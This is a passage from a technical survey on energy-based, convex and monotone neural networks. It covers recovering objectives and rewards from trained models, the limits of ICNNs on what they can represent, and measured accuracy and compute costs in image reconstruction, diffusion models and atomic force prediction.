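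Querol and colleagues propose a compromise, m∇E, which multiplies the gradient of an energy E by a learned positive number m that varies with the input. For example, if E = y and m = eˣ, the field is (0, eˣ), which always points towards higher E but is not a gradient. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a small model of this kind had an FID of 46.1 (lower is better), compared with 60.2 for the energy-only model and 59.0 for the unconstrained one. The unconstrained model can represent any rotation but still scored clearly worse than m∇E, so asymmetry cannot fully explain the results.

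Under the compromise, the field determines how E ranks outputs but not how much better one output is than another, because replacing E with exp(E) and m with m·exp(−E) leaves the field unchanged.

### Recovering an objective after training

If the remainder is small, an analyst can train the best available model first and look for an objective later, much as interpretability researchers study finished language models. The simplest method is to train a scalar function u to minimise the average of

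|∇u(x) − s(x)|²

If the points x come from p, the best u is the φ in Horvat and Pfister's decomposition, up to a constant. The analyst gets the nearest gradient field without knowing p.

*Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* applies this to diffusion models. Its energy network starts from the trained diffusion model's weights and learns to match that model's predictions, which are less noisy targets than individual clean images. On CIFAR-10, the original model had an FID of 2.21, the recovered energy 3.01, and an energy model trained directly 6.17. In theory, the nearest gradient field generates the same distribution as the original model if the training points follow the original model's distribution, so the gap between 2.21 and 3.01 probably comes from an imperfect fit. *Annealed Langevin Posterior Sampling (ALPS)* (2026) also recovers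 energies from diffusion models, for image restoration, and *Projected Energy Matching for Generative 3D Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of projection.

The nearest gradient field depends on the data as well as the network. For the rotation (−y, x), the nearest gradient field is the gradient of 0.6xy when the variances of x and y are 4 and 1, but zero when the variances are equal. Two analysts could therefore study the same network on different data and correctly report different objectives. If the network is a true gradient field, its potential is the same whatever data they use.

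Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, use a similar projection to recover what an agent is trying to achieve. They compare two diffusion models that generate trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through. The "base" model imitates undirected or poor behaviour, and the "expert" model imitates good behaviour. If the expert's probability for each trajectory is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward), then

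reward = log p_expert − log p_base + constant

The gradient of the reward is the difference between the two models' scores. Nuti and colleagues train a network ρ so that ∇ρ matches this difference as closely as possible, and call ρ the relative reward. The method doesn't require a simulator or further training of the agent.

Their clearest test used a ball rolling through a maze. In each of four mazes, they trained a base model on journeys between random points and eight expert models on journeys to a fixed goal. They then fitted a relative reward to each of the 32 experts with five random seeds. On average, the reward peaked at the true goal in 78% of cases. This is a good result for a method that never receives the goal, but about one answer in five was wrong even though the objective was just a location.

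In a second test, they used the relative reward to steer weak models of simulated walking and running robots. This raised the average score from 27.75 to 32.36, compared with 27.84 when steering with an ordinary classifier of base and expert behaviour. The reward also raised the score of a stronger model, which had not been used to fit it, from 71.44 to 78.78. Finally, they compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version modified to avoid harmful content. The reward separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy, and the lowest-scoring images typically had disturbing content.

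A relative reward describes only how two models differ. If both models take a route 80% of the time, that route's relative reward is zero, the same as for a route that both take 1% of the time. An auditor relying on relative rewards would therefore miss a flaw that a model shares with its predecessor.

### What an average error can hide

Those who want guarantees object that everything recovered after training is accurate only on average, and only near the data. If inputs of a certain kind have a probability of one in a million, a squared error of 10,000 on them adds just 0.01 to the average. A search for the input with the best recovered score may well end up where the recovered function is most wrong. A learned proximal network's regulariser can be bad there too, but it still correctly describes what the network does.

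The error is also hard to monitor. The average squared remainder cannot exceed the average squared error in the score, but engineers cannot determine the score error from the training loss, which also includes an unknown amount of noise that no network could predict. Computing the asymmetry exactly takes one backward pass per input dimension, or 3,072 passes for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Chao and colleagues use random vectors to estimate it with less computation, but their estimate is again an average over sampled inputs. In RED, an engineer cannot use the supposed objective to check progress, since it may rise while the algorithm is working normally.

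A model can also produce good samples but lead to wrong conclusions about the data. Horvat and Pfister trained two models on points from a two-dimensional normal distribution placed in five-dimensional space, and tracked how small changes to the starting noise affected the final sample. In the model with an energy, two of the five directions behaved differently from the others, correctly revealing the two dimensions, but in the unconstrained model all five behaved alike. Neither a larger network nor a penalty on asymmetry fixed this. Horvat and Pfister recommend a gradient field for questions of this kind.

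Combining models can make a harmless remainder harmful. For example, the field (−4y, x) does not change the Gaussian distribution with variances 4 and 1. Multiplying that distribution by a Gaussian with variances 1 and 4 gives a product with variance 0.8 in both directions. The product's lines of constant density are circles, and (−4y, x) pushes samples across them. According to *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025), combining diffusion models directly can introduce rotation and make planning unstable. The paper uses energy functions to prevent this.

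## What convex and monotone networks cannot represent efficiently

Critics of built-in objectives are right that the constraints limit a network before training begins, because non-negative weights reduce the set of functions it can represent. How much this matters varies a great deal by function. There are some functions that no constrained network can represent, however large, and others that it can represent only with far more layers or neurons than an ordinary network needs.

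### Functions out of reach at any size

An input-convex neural network (ICNN) has non-negative weights and convex activations that force its output to be convex, so it cannot fit a target that curves downward, such as −x² for x between −1 and 1. A convex function's value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1, so a network that fits −x² well at both ends must fit it badly at 0. The convex function with the smallest maximum error is the constant −½, which is off by ½ at 0 and at both ends. Adding neurons does not reduce this error.

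How much the restriction to convex functions matters depends on the network's purpose. Suppose an agent picks the action with the lowest energy and can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The energy should be low on both sides and high in the middle, but a convex function cannot have that shape. For Gaussian noise, however, the restriction does not exclude the denoiser with the smallest squared error. Its Jacobian equals the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. Covariance matrices are symmetric and positive semidefinite, so this denoiser is always the gradient of a convex function, and a learned proximal network (LPN) can in principle approximate it.

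In *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) suggest a test that takes little compute for when the target's shape is unknown. It involves training a small ordinary network on the data, a small ICNN on the same data, and another ICNN on the data with the sign of the target values reversed. The target is roughly convex if the first ICNN comes close to the ordinary network's accuracy, and roughly concave if the second does.

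If every weight in a network is non-negative and every activation is ReLU, the function max(t, 0), then the output is both convex and monotone. However, such networks cannot approximate every convex, monotone function. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that these networks' average error in approximating max(x₁, x₂), which is convex and monotone, stays above a fixed positive number on the unit square, however large the network.

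Raising the inputs of a ReLU network with non-negative weights can switch units on but not off, so the output's slope in each input never falls. The slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁, however, falls from 1 at (0.5, 0.2) to 0 at (0.6, 0.9), where both inputs are higher. Such a network therefore cannot express a risk score equal to the worse of two risks, or any other score in which raising one input reduces the effect of another.

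A network with only positive weights can approximate max(x₁, x₂) if its activations level off. For inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum equals the share of thresholds between 0 and 1 that at least one input exceeds. A first layer of steep S-shaped units can compare each input with many thresholds, a second layer can check whether either input passed each threshold, and the output can average the results. Monotone scores should therefore not rely on ReLU alone.

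### Every convex function is reachable, at a price

*Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) proves that ICNNs can approximate any convex function of bounded steepness on a closed, bounded convex region by taking the maximum of enough affine functions (linear functions plus constants).

Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, calculate the network size needed for convex functions. A maximum of m affine functions of d inputs needs m − 1 hidden layers with one neuron each, and (d + 1)m parameters. For smooth convex functions, reaching an average error of ε in both the values and the gradients takes at most on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters. The gradients matter because an LPN's gradient is its denoiser. Park and Kim show that the same rate holds for softplus, the smooth activation that LPNs use.

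For a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and an error of 0.1, ε⁻ᵈ is 10⁶⁴, so the theorem is no use for networks that anyone could build. But this is the worst case, and many functions need far smaller networks. For example, the sum of max(xᵢ, 0) over K inputs has 2ᴷ affine pieces, but an ICNN computes it with K neurons.

### Why non-negative weights waste depth

The clearest evidence of inefficiency concerns the maximum of n numbers. An ordinary ReLU network can find it like a knockout tournament. It computes p = max(a, b) and q = max(c, d) in one layer, and in the next

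max(p, q) = max(p − q, 0) + q

An ordinary ReLU network can compute the maximum of 100 numbers in seven hidden layers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the results in pairs, and so on. Comparing two intermediate maxima, p and q, requires the difference p − q. An input convex neural network (ICNN) cannot form this difference, because q already contains a hidden value and hidden values may only have non-negative weights. It can compare a computed maximum with a raw input, since raw inputs may have weights of either sign, but each layer then brings in only one new number, so 100 numbers take 99 layers.

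Bakaev and colleagues prove that no ICNN can do better. It needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, however wide the layers are. Their proof translates functions into shapes. A maximum of linear functions v₁·x, …, vₘ·x becomes the smallest convex shape that contains the points v₁, …, vₘ. The maximum of two numbers is then a line segment, of three numbers a triangle, and of four a tetrahedron. Constant offsets do not help with such functions, so the proof can ignore them. Every operation in an ICNN now has a geometric counterpart:

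- A linear function of the inputs is a single point.
- A sum of functions with positive weights is a sum of scaled shapes, which contains every sum of one point from each.
- A ReLU extends a shape just enough to include the origin.

Adding two segments that point in different directions gives a parallelogram. But a sum is a triangle only if every shape in it is a point or a scaled copy of that triangle. The same holds for tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents, so addition never creates these shapes from simpler ones. A ReLU can, but it adds only one corner. To produce a tetrahedron, it must start with the triangle opposite the new corner. A ReLU in an earlier layer must have made that triangle from a segment, and one in a layer before that must have made the segment from a point. Each layer therefore raises the dimension of these shapes by at most one, and the shape for n numbers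 has dimension n − 1.

An ordinary network can subtract shapes as well as add them, which makes it much more powerful. In *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove that two hidden layers are enough to represent every continuous piecewise-linear function of any number of inputs. Researchers had conjectured that computing the maximum of n numbers needs about log₂ n layers. A two-layer network for five numbers disproved the conjecture, a computer-assisted search extended the two-layer result to twelve, and Brunck and colleagues proved it for every n.

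Comparing two layers with 99 exaggerates the practical difference. One of the two proofs by Brunck and colleagues combines n! · 2ⁿ⁻² shapes with positive and negative signs, or about 929 million shapes for ten numbers, while the 99-layer ICNN for 100 numbers has only 99 neurons. The seven-layer tournament is a fairer comparison. The bound for ICNNs also concerns exact computation, which no trained network needs, and it depends on ReLU. Bakaev and colleagues report an argument by Valerdi that the necessary depth drops to the order of log n if each unit instead outputs the larger of two weighted sums.

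The gap exists even for functions of three inputs. Bakaev and colleagues also show that for every k, there is a convex function of three inputs that an ordinary network can compute with two hidden layers but no ICNN can compute with k hidden layers. An ICNN with on the order of k² layers can compute this function.

Some functions also require very large ICNNs, even though fast algorithms for them are well known. One example is the largest total weight achievable by pairing people up, given a weight for every possible pair. This is a maximum of linear functions, but *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) proves that any ICNN computing it exactly must be exponentially large. A ReLU ICNN is equivalent to a linear programme with about two inequalities per neuron, and no small linear programme describes this problem. The bound does not show that an ordinary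 network could be small.

### A convex function with a negative weight

Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Let a = max(x₁, 0) and b = max(x₂, 0), and take

f = max(−a + b − 1, 0) + max(2a + b − ½, 0)

This network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. It is convex despite the weight of −1 on a, because the overall weight on a is never negative. When the first term is positive, b is greater than 1 + a, so the second term is positive too and the overall weight on a is −1 + 2 = 1. Elsewhere that weight is 2 or 0. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no ICNN with the same number of layers and neurons computes f. A large enough ICNN does, so the ICNN rule only increases the network size needed here.

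With one hidden layer, an ICNN can exactly compute any convex function that an ordinary network of the same width can, but there are convex functions that only the ordinary network can approximate. *Learning Mesh Motion Techniques with Application to Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2022) shows that a sum of ReLU units with non-negative weights cannot approximate max(x + y, x − y, 0), however many units it has. The graph of this function has three creases that end at the origin, but each ReLU unit creases the graph along an entire straight line, and units with positive weights cannot cancel each other's creases. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can approximate the function by using many units, some with positive weights and some with negative. An ICNN with two hidden layers can compute it exactly.

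Exact recovery needs only a convex output, so it would also work for the network f. Gagneux and colleagues also provide a procedure that checks whether a trained ReLU network is convex, so a designer could in principle allow some negative weights and check for convexity after training. They describe the procedure as practical for small networks, which rules out most image denoisers.

### Why quadratics are expensive

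The quadratic ½|y|² is the potential of a denoiser that returns its input unchanged, which a good denoiser for lightly corrupted images nearly does. A ReLU ICNN can only approximate the quadratic's curvature with flat pieces. *SOC-ICNN* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) shows that if a flat piece is within ε of ½|y|² throughout the region where it applies, no two points in that region are more than 4√ε apart. An error of one ten-thousandth on the interval from 0 to 1 therefore requires at least 25 pieces. The same accuracy on the ten-dimensional unit cube requires at least about 4 × 10¹⁶ pieces.

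A network can have many more pieces than parameters, so this need not be the severe inefficiency in parameters that Liu, Hu and Peng take it to be. *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (2026) notes that a network which stores every piece separately may need many parameters, and presents deep ICNNs as the solution. Even one hidden layer of N neurons can divide d-dimensional space into on the order of Nᵈ pieces, because each neuron adds a flat boundary where the slope changes. For example, the ten-dimensional quadratic is a sum of ten one-dimensional quadratics, and about 790 neurons approximate it to within one ten-thousandth.

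The more serious problem is that depth does not reduce the number of neurons needed. With one input, each ReLU unit in an ICNN acts on a convex function, which crosses zero at most twice, so the unit adds at most two corners to the graph. An error of one ten-billionth requires 25,000 pieces, so at least 12,500 neurons, however they are arranged. An ordinary network can fold the input range in half at every layer, which requires negative weights and doubles the number of pieces each time. It needs about 16 layers of a few neurons each.

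Hundrieser, Kong and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Hyper Input Convex Neural Networks for Shape Constrained Learning and Optimal Transport*, restore the benefit of depth with maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. They prove that their networks, HyCNNs, need exponentially fewer parameters than ICNNs to approximate quadratics to a given precision. A short construction for x² on the interval from −1 to 1 shows how maxout can help:

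h₀ = |x|

h₁ = max(2h₀ − ½, ½)

h₂ = max(2h₁ − ¼, 2h₀ + ¼)

All the weights on earlier values are non-negative, so each h is convex. The sum (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)/4 − 21/64 lies between x² − 1/64 and x². Each further unit in this pattern doubles the number of pieces and divides the error by four. The third line compares two computed values, which a ReLU unit in an ICNN cannot do.

Hundrieser and colleagues found that HyCNNs predicted better than ICNNs and ordinary networks on synthetic convex regression tasks. HyCNNs also often did better than ICNN-based methods at learning to map one distribution onto another, including on gene-activity data from single cells. Since a HyCNN is always convex, it keeps the exact link to a regulariser. To serve as an LPN, it would need a smoothed maximum, because otherwise its gradient jumps between fixed values. Liu, Hu and Peng instead add quadratic terms and lengths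 such as |Ax + d| to an ICNN, which also preserves convexity.

Softplus networks can also approximate a quadratic with few neurons, because softplus is already curved. The sum of softplus(sx) and softplus(−sx), multiplied by 2/s² and shifted by a constant, matches ½x² on the unit interval to within s²/48. With s = 0.1, two neurons give an error of about 0.0002, but their output weights are 200. For LPNs, network size is therefore less of an obstacle to representing quadratics than finding such weights in training.

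### Training with non-negative weights

Resetting negative weights to zero after each training step shrinks many of the updates. For example, a weight of 0.01 that the step would lower by 0.05 falls by only 0.01. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira note that this clipping can slow convergence, and that a somewhat higher learning rate often helps.

*A Lift for Input-Convex Neural Net Training* (Siahkoohi, 2026) finds that a weight clipped to zero still receives its full gradient and leaves zero as soon as an update increases it, contrary to the common claim that clipped weights get stuck. The problem is that each update uses a small random batch of examples, and this randomness keeps pushing the weight back to zero, so training never settles on which weights should be zero.

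Training can stall with the smooth alternative, which stores an unconstrained number u and uses softplus(u) as the weight. The gradient with respect to u is the weight's gradient times the slope of softplus at u. At u = −5, that slope is 0.0067, so the gradient with respect to u is about 150 times smaller than the weight's. The random variation between batches, which might otherwise move the weight out of a poor position, shrinks by the same factor. By a classical law for random motion, the time to cross a barrier in the loss grows exponentially as this variation falls. Siahkoohi notes that storing the weight as an exponential has the same problem.

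Siahkoohi's remedy, the lift, replaces the weight u with b + h(X), where b is a trainable number and h is a second network that takes the current batch X as input. The weight then varies with the same batch that determines its gradient. Siahkoohi proves that this dependence changes the size of the random updates, and that when it makes them larger, a stalled weight escapes sooner if the steps are small enough. However, the lift is not guaranteed to make the updates larger.

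In tests on one-dimensional energy models, the lift fitted the target more closely than softplus alone in every paired run, and it did better than clipping in every run on three of the four targets. On a convex regulariser for images, it reached the same reconstruction about three times faster than softplus alone. The methods performed similarly where almost no weights had stalled. After training, h is given a fixed set of examples, so the weights become constant and the result is an ordinary ICNN with the same guarantee.

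### Relaxing convexity

A designer can also weaken the convexity requirement. Each network below still outputs a scalar ψ, but the gradient of ψ may no longer be a proximal operator. If it isn't, there is no regulariser to recover from it.

| Output ψ | Is ∇ψ always a proximal operator? | What an analyst can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Yes | ψ and the regulariser |
| Semiconvex (weakly convex) | No | ψ, and a regulariser for a modified map |
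| Quasiconvex | No | ψ, and sometimes a convex function with the same ranking |
| Difference of two convex functions | No | ψ |

A function is called "semiconvex" or "weakly convex" if adding (ρ/2)|x|² makes it convex for some fixed ρ. Park and Kim build such networks by subtracting that term from an ICNN, so with ρ = 2 they can represent −x². The network's gradient may then not be a proximal operator, but adding ρx to it recovers the gradient of the ICNN, which is a proximal operator. The relaxation works better if the semiconvex network ψ is itself the regulariser. If ρ < 1, the proximal problem ½|y − x|² + ψ(x) has a single minimum, which standard solvers can find. LPNs already allow regularisers of this kind, because theirs need only become convex after adding ½|x|².

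Between any two points, a quasiconvex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. One type, which Park and Kim call convex transformable, is an increasing function of a convex function g. An analyst can read g from the network, and minimising g also minimises the quasiconvex function. This guarantee no longer holds once the objective includes another term. For example, 2min(|x|, 1) is quasiconvex, but adding the misfit ½(x − 2)² gives two minima, at 0 and at 2. Other quasiconvex functions cannot be written as an increasing function of a single convex function. For these, Park and Kim's approximation theorem covers only values, not gradients.

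*CDiNN* (2021) subtracts one convex function from another. Such differences can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The earlier rule max(|y| − 1, 0), which is not a proximal operator, is the derivative of one such difference, ½max(y − 1, 0)² − ½max(−y − 1, 0)². *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses differences of convex functions to explain trained networks, but the two parts are not unique. Adding x² to both leaves the output unchanged, so only their difference is meaningful, and an analyst cannot treat one part as a reward and the other as a penalty. An ordinary network with a scalar output can represent the same difference without non-negative weights or the extra depth they require.

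## What the constraints cost in accuracy and computing time

Researchers have measured how much accuracy constrained networks lose in image reconstruction, image generation and the simulation of atoms. Theorems about network size don't establish this loss for real photographs, scans or molecules, because they concern exact representation and worst cases. The loss depends mainly on the constraint. The mildest requires the output to be the gradient of a scalar energy. A stricter one requires the network to be an exact proximal operator, and the strictest also requires the regulariser to be convex.

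### Learned regularisers on the same photographs and scans

Hertrich and colleagues made the best comparison for images, running ten kinds of learned regulariser in one code base. They trained on 400 greyscale photographs and tested on 68 others, after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They then applied the regularisers learned from photographs to CT scans taken from 60 angles, adjusting only strength and scale. In a third test, they trained on CT scans. The table gives the best PSNR in decibels for seven of the regularisers and four reference methods.

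| Method | Parameters | Denoising | CT, trained on photographs | CT, trained on CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex ridge regulariser | 15,000 | 28.01 | 32.17 | 32.30 |
| Input-convex network (ICNN) | 26,000 | 27.90 | 31.99 | 32.16 |
| Weakly convex ridge regulariser | 15,000 | 28.60 | 32.65 | 32.85 |
| Difference of two ICNNs | 53,000 | 28.58 | 32.45 | 32.56 |
| Learned proximal network (LPN) | 4 million | 28.33 | 31.29 | 32.08 |
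| Total deep variation | 400,000 | 29.24 | 33.23 | 33.67 |
| Least-squares residual | 4 million | 29.27 | 33.11 | 33.72 |
| Total variation (hand-designed) | – | 27.30 | 30.99 | 30.99 |
| DRUNet (unconstrained) | 32.6 million | 29.41 | – | – |
| U-Net clean-up (unconstrained) | 34.5 million | – | – | 33.03 |
| Learned primal-dual (unconstrained) | 1 million | – | – | 33.71 |

A ridge regulariser passes the image through learned filters and adds up a simple penalty on their responses. Total deep variation uses a deeper network to give every pixel an energy. The least-squares residual is ½|x − N(x)|², the form Hurault and colleagues chose for their gradient-step denoiser. Neither total deep variation nor the least-squares residual has to be convex. Learned primal-dual copies the steps of an optimisation algorithm but replaces the proximal operators with unconstrained networks.

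Requiring an energy reduces accuracy very little here. The least-squares residual is 0.14 decibels behind DRUNet (about 3% more squared error), even though DRUNet has eight times as many parameters and was trained on far more images. On CT scans, the same energy matches learned primal-dual and beats the U-Net. When denoising, the convex ICNN has about 37% more squared error than the least-squares residual, and the LPN has about 24% more.

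PSNR does not capture everything that matters to a user. In a photograph of a castle, the reconstructions from the two large energies showed an attractive window that differed significantly from the real one. Hertrich and colleagues regard this as a mild form of a problem they associate with unconstrained networks, which may invent structures that resemble their training data. They did not detect invented structures with the other regularisers. The convex models gave the worst-looking images overall, but a radiologist might still prefer a blurred image to one with invented details.

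### Separating the architecture from the training

The energies that performed best were also trained with the best method, bilevel training. In this method, a program solves the reconstruction problem for a training image, compares the solution with the clean image, and adjusts the regulariser to reduce the difference. This comes close to training directly for PSNR. Two other methods need less computation and never solve the reconstruction problem. Adversarial training trains the regulariser to give clean images low values and corrupted images high ones. Score matching adds a little noise to clean images and trains the regulariser's gradient to predict the noise.

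| Regulariser | Bilevel | Adversarial | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNN | 27.90 | 27.77 | 27.73 |
| Weakly convex ridge | 28.60 | 28.48 | 28.48 |
| Difference of two ICNNs | 28.58 | 28.20 | 27.93 |
| Total deep variation | 29.24 | 28.62 | 27.96 |
| Least-squares residual | 29.27 | – | 27.61 |

With score matching, the least-squares residual denoises slightly worse than a convex network with about 150 times fewer parameters. Hertrich and colleagues note that score matching with very little noise leaves a regulariser imprecise where clean images are rare. They trained with a noise level of 0.03 and tested with 0.1, so the test images probably lay in such regions. Convexity greatly limits the errors a function can make there, which would explain why the convex network's results hardly depend on the training method.

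The LPN scores 28.33 decibels when trained with proximal matching, the loss that rewards outputs very close to the clean image. This is higher than either large energy trained with score matching, and 0.29 decibels lower than total deep variation with adversarial training. An unknown part of the 0.94-decibel gap between the LPN and the best energy comes from training, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to requiring an exact proximal operator.

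Theory also suggests that the architecture isn't the main obstacle, because a large enough LPN can approximate the denoiser that minimises squared error. Proximal matching instead trains the network to output the most probable image, which tends to have a lower PSNR. Training the same LPN on squared error would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in training loss. But its regulariser would then no longer approximate the negative log-prior, as the test on the Laplace distribution showed.

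The accuracy lost to convexity is easier to isolate, because the two ridge regularisers have the same size and nearly the same design, and both had bilevel training. Letting the penalty curve slightly downwards raised the PSNR by 0.59 decibels in denoising and by about 0.5 on CT scans. In denoising, this relaxation keeps the main benefit of convexity, because the misfit curves upwards enough to make the whole objective convex. A CT scan from 60 angles leaves some features of the image almost unmeasured. The misfit hardly changes as those features vary, so it can't offset the penalty's downward curvature.

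ICNNs have a further drawback that has little to do with convexity. The convex ridge regulariser did slightly better than the ICNN in all three tests, with fewer parameters. Hertrich and colleagues found ICNNs with more than two layers difficult to train and not significantly better. They leave open whether another way of keeping the weights non-negative would help.

### Two different pictures of learned proximal networks

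The LPN did worst on CT. After training on photographs, it beat total variation by only 0.30 decibels and was 0.70 decibels behind the convex ICNN. Training on CT scans raised its score to 32.08 decibels, still just below the ICNN. An LPN's regulariser can be non-convex, so convexity cannot be the reason. One possible cause is that the LPN's regulariser is available only through its proximal operator, and its strength depends on the noise used in training. This makes it harder to tune for a new scanner than an explicit regulariser.

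The paper that introduced LPNs reports much more favourable results. Fang and colleagues used plug-and-play with four denoisers to deblur 20 photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, varying the width of the blur and the amount of noise. The results below are in decibels.

| Denoiser | Blur 1, noise 0.02 | Blur 1, noise 0.04 | Blur 2, noise 0.02 | Blur 2, noise 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
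| BM3D | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| DnCNN | 32.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 28.3 |
| Gradient-step denoiser | 33.0 | 31.4 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| LPN | 33.0 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |

The LPN is at most 0.2 decibels behind the gradient-step denoiser and clearly ahead of DnCNN. However, Hurault and colleagues had trained this version of the gradient-step denoiser with a penalty for breaking the Lipschitz bound, so it was constrained too. The unconstrained methods were a hand-designed filter and a fairly old network. The comparison therefore shows that an exact guarantee loses little accuracy relative to an approximate one, but it doesn't test an LPN against a large unconstrained denoiser. Cropped faces are also much more alike than general photographs, which makes a good prior easier to learn.

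On 128 CT scans taken from 200 angles, the LPN scored 34.14 decibels, compared with 33.48 for an adversarial regulariser and 34.76 for a method trained for that scanner. The LPN's lead over the adversarial regulariser was far greater in compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from many fewer measurements than it has pixels. With one measurement for every 16 pixels, the LPN scored 38.03 and the adversarial regulariser 29.71, a nearly sevenfold difference in squared error.

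That advantage over adversarial training did not hold in the later study, in which Hertrich and colleagues trained on CT scans. Adversarially trained regularisers scored between 31.93 and 32.48, and the LPN scored 32.08. Fang and his co-author Jeremias Sulam both contributed to that study, so inexperience with LPNs is unlikely to explain the poor result. The later scans used fewer angles, and the rival architectures were newer. Since every method also had the same data and test conditions, the later study is the better guide to how LPNs rank.

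Computing time varied more than accuracy. On one graphics card, the LPN took 15.2 hours to train for denoising. With a fast approximate form of bilevel training, the least-squares residual took 13.3 hours, the ICNN 0.8 and the weakly convex ridge regulariser 0.7. More exact bilevel training raised the time for the least-squares residual to 41.2 hours without improving PSNR. Once trained, the LPN needed 0.27 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for the ICNN and 1.21 for total deep variation.

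For someone who only wants a good reconstruction with a computable objective, the weakly convex ridge regulariser has the best trade-off between accuracy and computation in this study. It outperforms the LPN on every test with under 1% of the parameters and about 5% of the training time, and its value can be computed directly.

### Generating images when the noise level is known

Results from early diffusion models suggested that learning an energy reduces image quality. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, suspected that differences in network design were responsible, and found that energy models could perform as well as unconstrained models of similar structure. However, *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* still described energy models as noticeably inferior in 2025, while Dai and Du wrote in November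 2026 that they had reached comparable but not better quality.

In theory, requiring a diffusion model's output to be a gradient does not reduce quality if the model receives the noise level, because its ideal output at each level is already a gradient. Any remaining gap must therefore come from the network's design, training or limited size.

The extra computing time, however, is unavoidable, because an energy model produces an output by computing the energy and then running a backward pass to find its gradient. Training also requires differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights. In Querol and colleagues' experiments, this made each training step about three times as long.

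### Generating images when the noise level is hidden

The theory changes for Equilibrium Matching, a method by Wang and Du that uses one field for all noise levels. In training, a program blends a clean image x with noise ε to give

z = γx + (1 − γ)ε

and the network learns to output c(γ)(ε − x), where c is a chosen function that falls to zero for clean images. The network sees z but not γ. To generate an image, it starts from noise and repeatedly steps against the field, as in gradient descent.

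Querol and colleagues analyse an example that shows how hiding γ can create rotation. Suppose the only clean image is the point a = (1, 0), γ is ½ or ¼ with equal chance, and c is 4 in both cases. Since ε − a equals (z − a)/(1 − γ), the target is 8(z − a) when γ is ½ and about 5.33(z − a) when γ is ¼. Both are gradients, and a network given γ could output the right one as the gradient of an energy.

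A network that isn't given γ has to output an average over its possible values. This average still points directly away from a, but its strength depends on how likely each value of γ is at z. At (0, 0) the average is 6.91(z − a), and at (2, 0) it is 6.07(z − a), although both points are one unit from a. Suppose a closed path leaves a to the left, follows a half-circle around a and returns from the right. The half-circle contributes nothing to the line integral of the field, because the field is at right angles to it. The outward and inward parts don't cancel, because the field is stronger on the left. The integral is therefore not zero, so the field is not the gradient of any energy.

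The problem depends on the training target. If c(γ) were 1 − γ, the target would be z − a for both values of γ, and an energy could represent it exactly. When c is 4, an energy alone cannot represent the average target, but the compromise m∇E can, where E is ½|z − a|² and m is the varying strength.

Querol and colleagues tested all three kinds of model on images. The table shows their Fréchet inception distances, on which lower is better.

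| Data and model | Unconstrained | Energy only | m∇E |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, B/4 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, scaled up to B/2 | 33.2 | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.85 | 8.20 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.70 | 11.43 | 7.37 |

The energy-only model falls further behind on ImageNet at larger scale, as expected if the constraint causes an error that a bigger network cannot remove. In the last three rows, m∇E closes between 60% and 87% of the gap. The remaining gap is unsurprising because m∇E can represent only some kinds of rotation.

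However, these figures probably overstate how much the constraint worsens results on ImageNet, because the energy-only models are much more sensitive than the unconstrained models to the step size used to generate images. Over a fourfold range of step sizes, the energy-only models' distances varied by 43.6 for B/4 and 51.1 for B/2, whereas the unconstrained models' distances varied by at most 2.3. The gap of 11.7 at a single step size could therefore be partly due to tuning. The models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used a different sampler and still showed a clear gap, which suggests that the constraint is responsible for some of the difference. Querol and colleagues trained each model only once.

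The energy-only model also did badly at combining image classes. Energies should make this easier because they can be added, but adding them helps little if the resulting images are poor. Querol and colleagues combined pairs of classes and counted how often a separate classifier recognised both in the result. For B/2, the success rate was 1.4% for the energy-only model, 29.4% for the unconstrained model and 31.8% for m∇E.

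### Forces between atoms

In atomic simulation, the objective is the potential energy V of a collection of atoms, which depends on their positions. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of V with respect to that atom's position. Chemists find stable structures by minimising V, and simulate motion by repeatedly computing the forces and moving the atoms a tiny distance. Neural networks now often replace the slow quantum calculations of V. A conservative model predicts V and differentiates it to get the forces, while a direct model predicts the three force components for each atom.

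*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) compared computing forces by differentiating the energy with predicting them directly. Differentiating the energy typically makes a prediction take two to three times as long and training three times as long. Simulations may need millions of force evaluations, so direct prediction is tempting.

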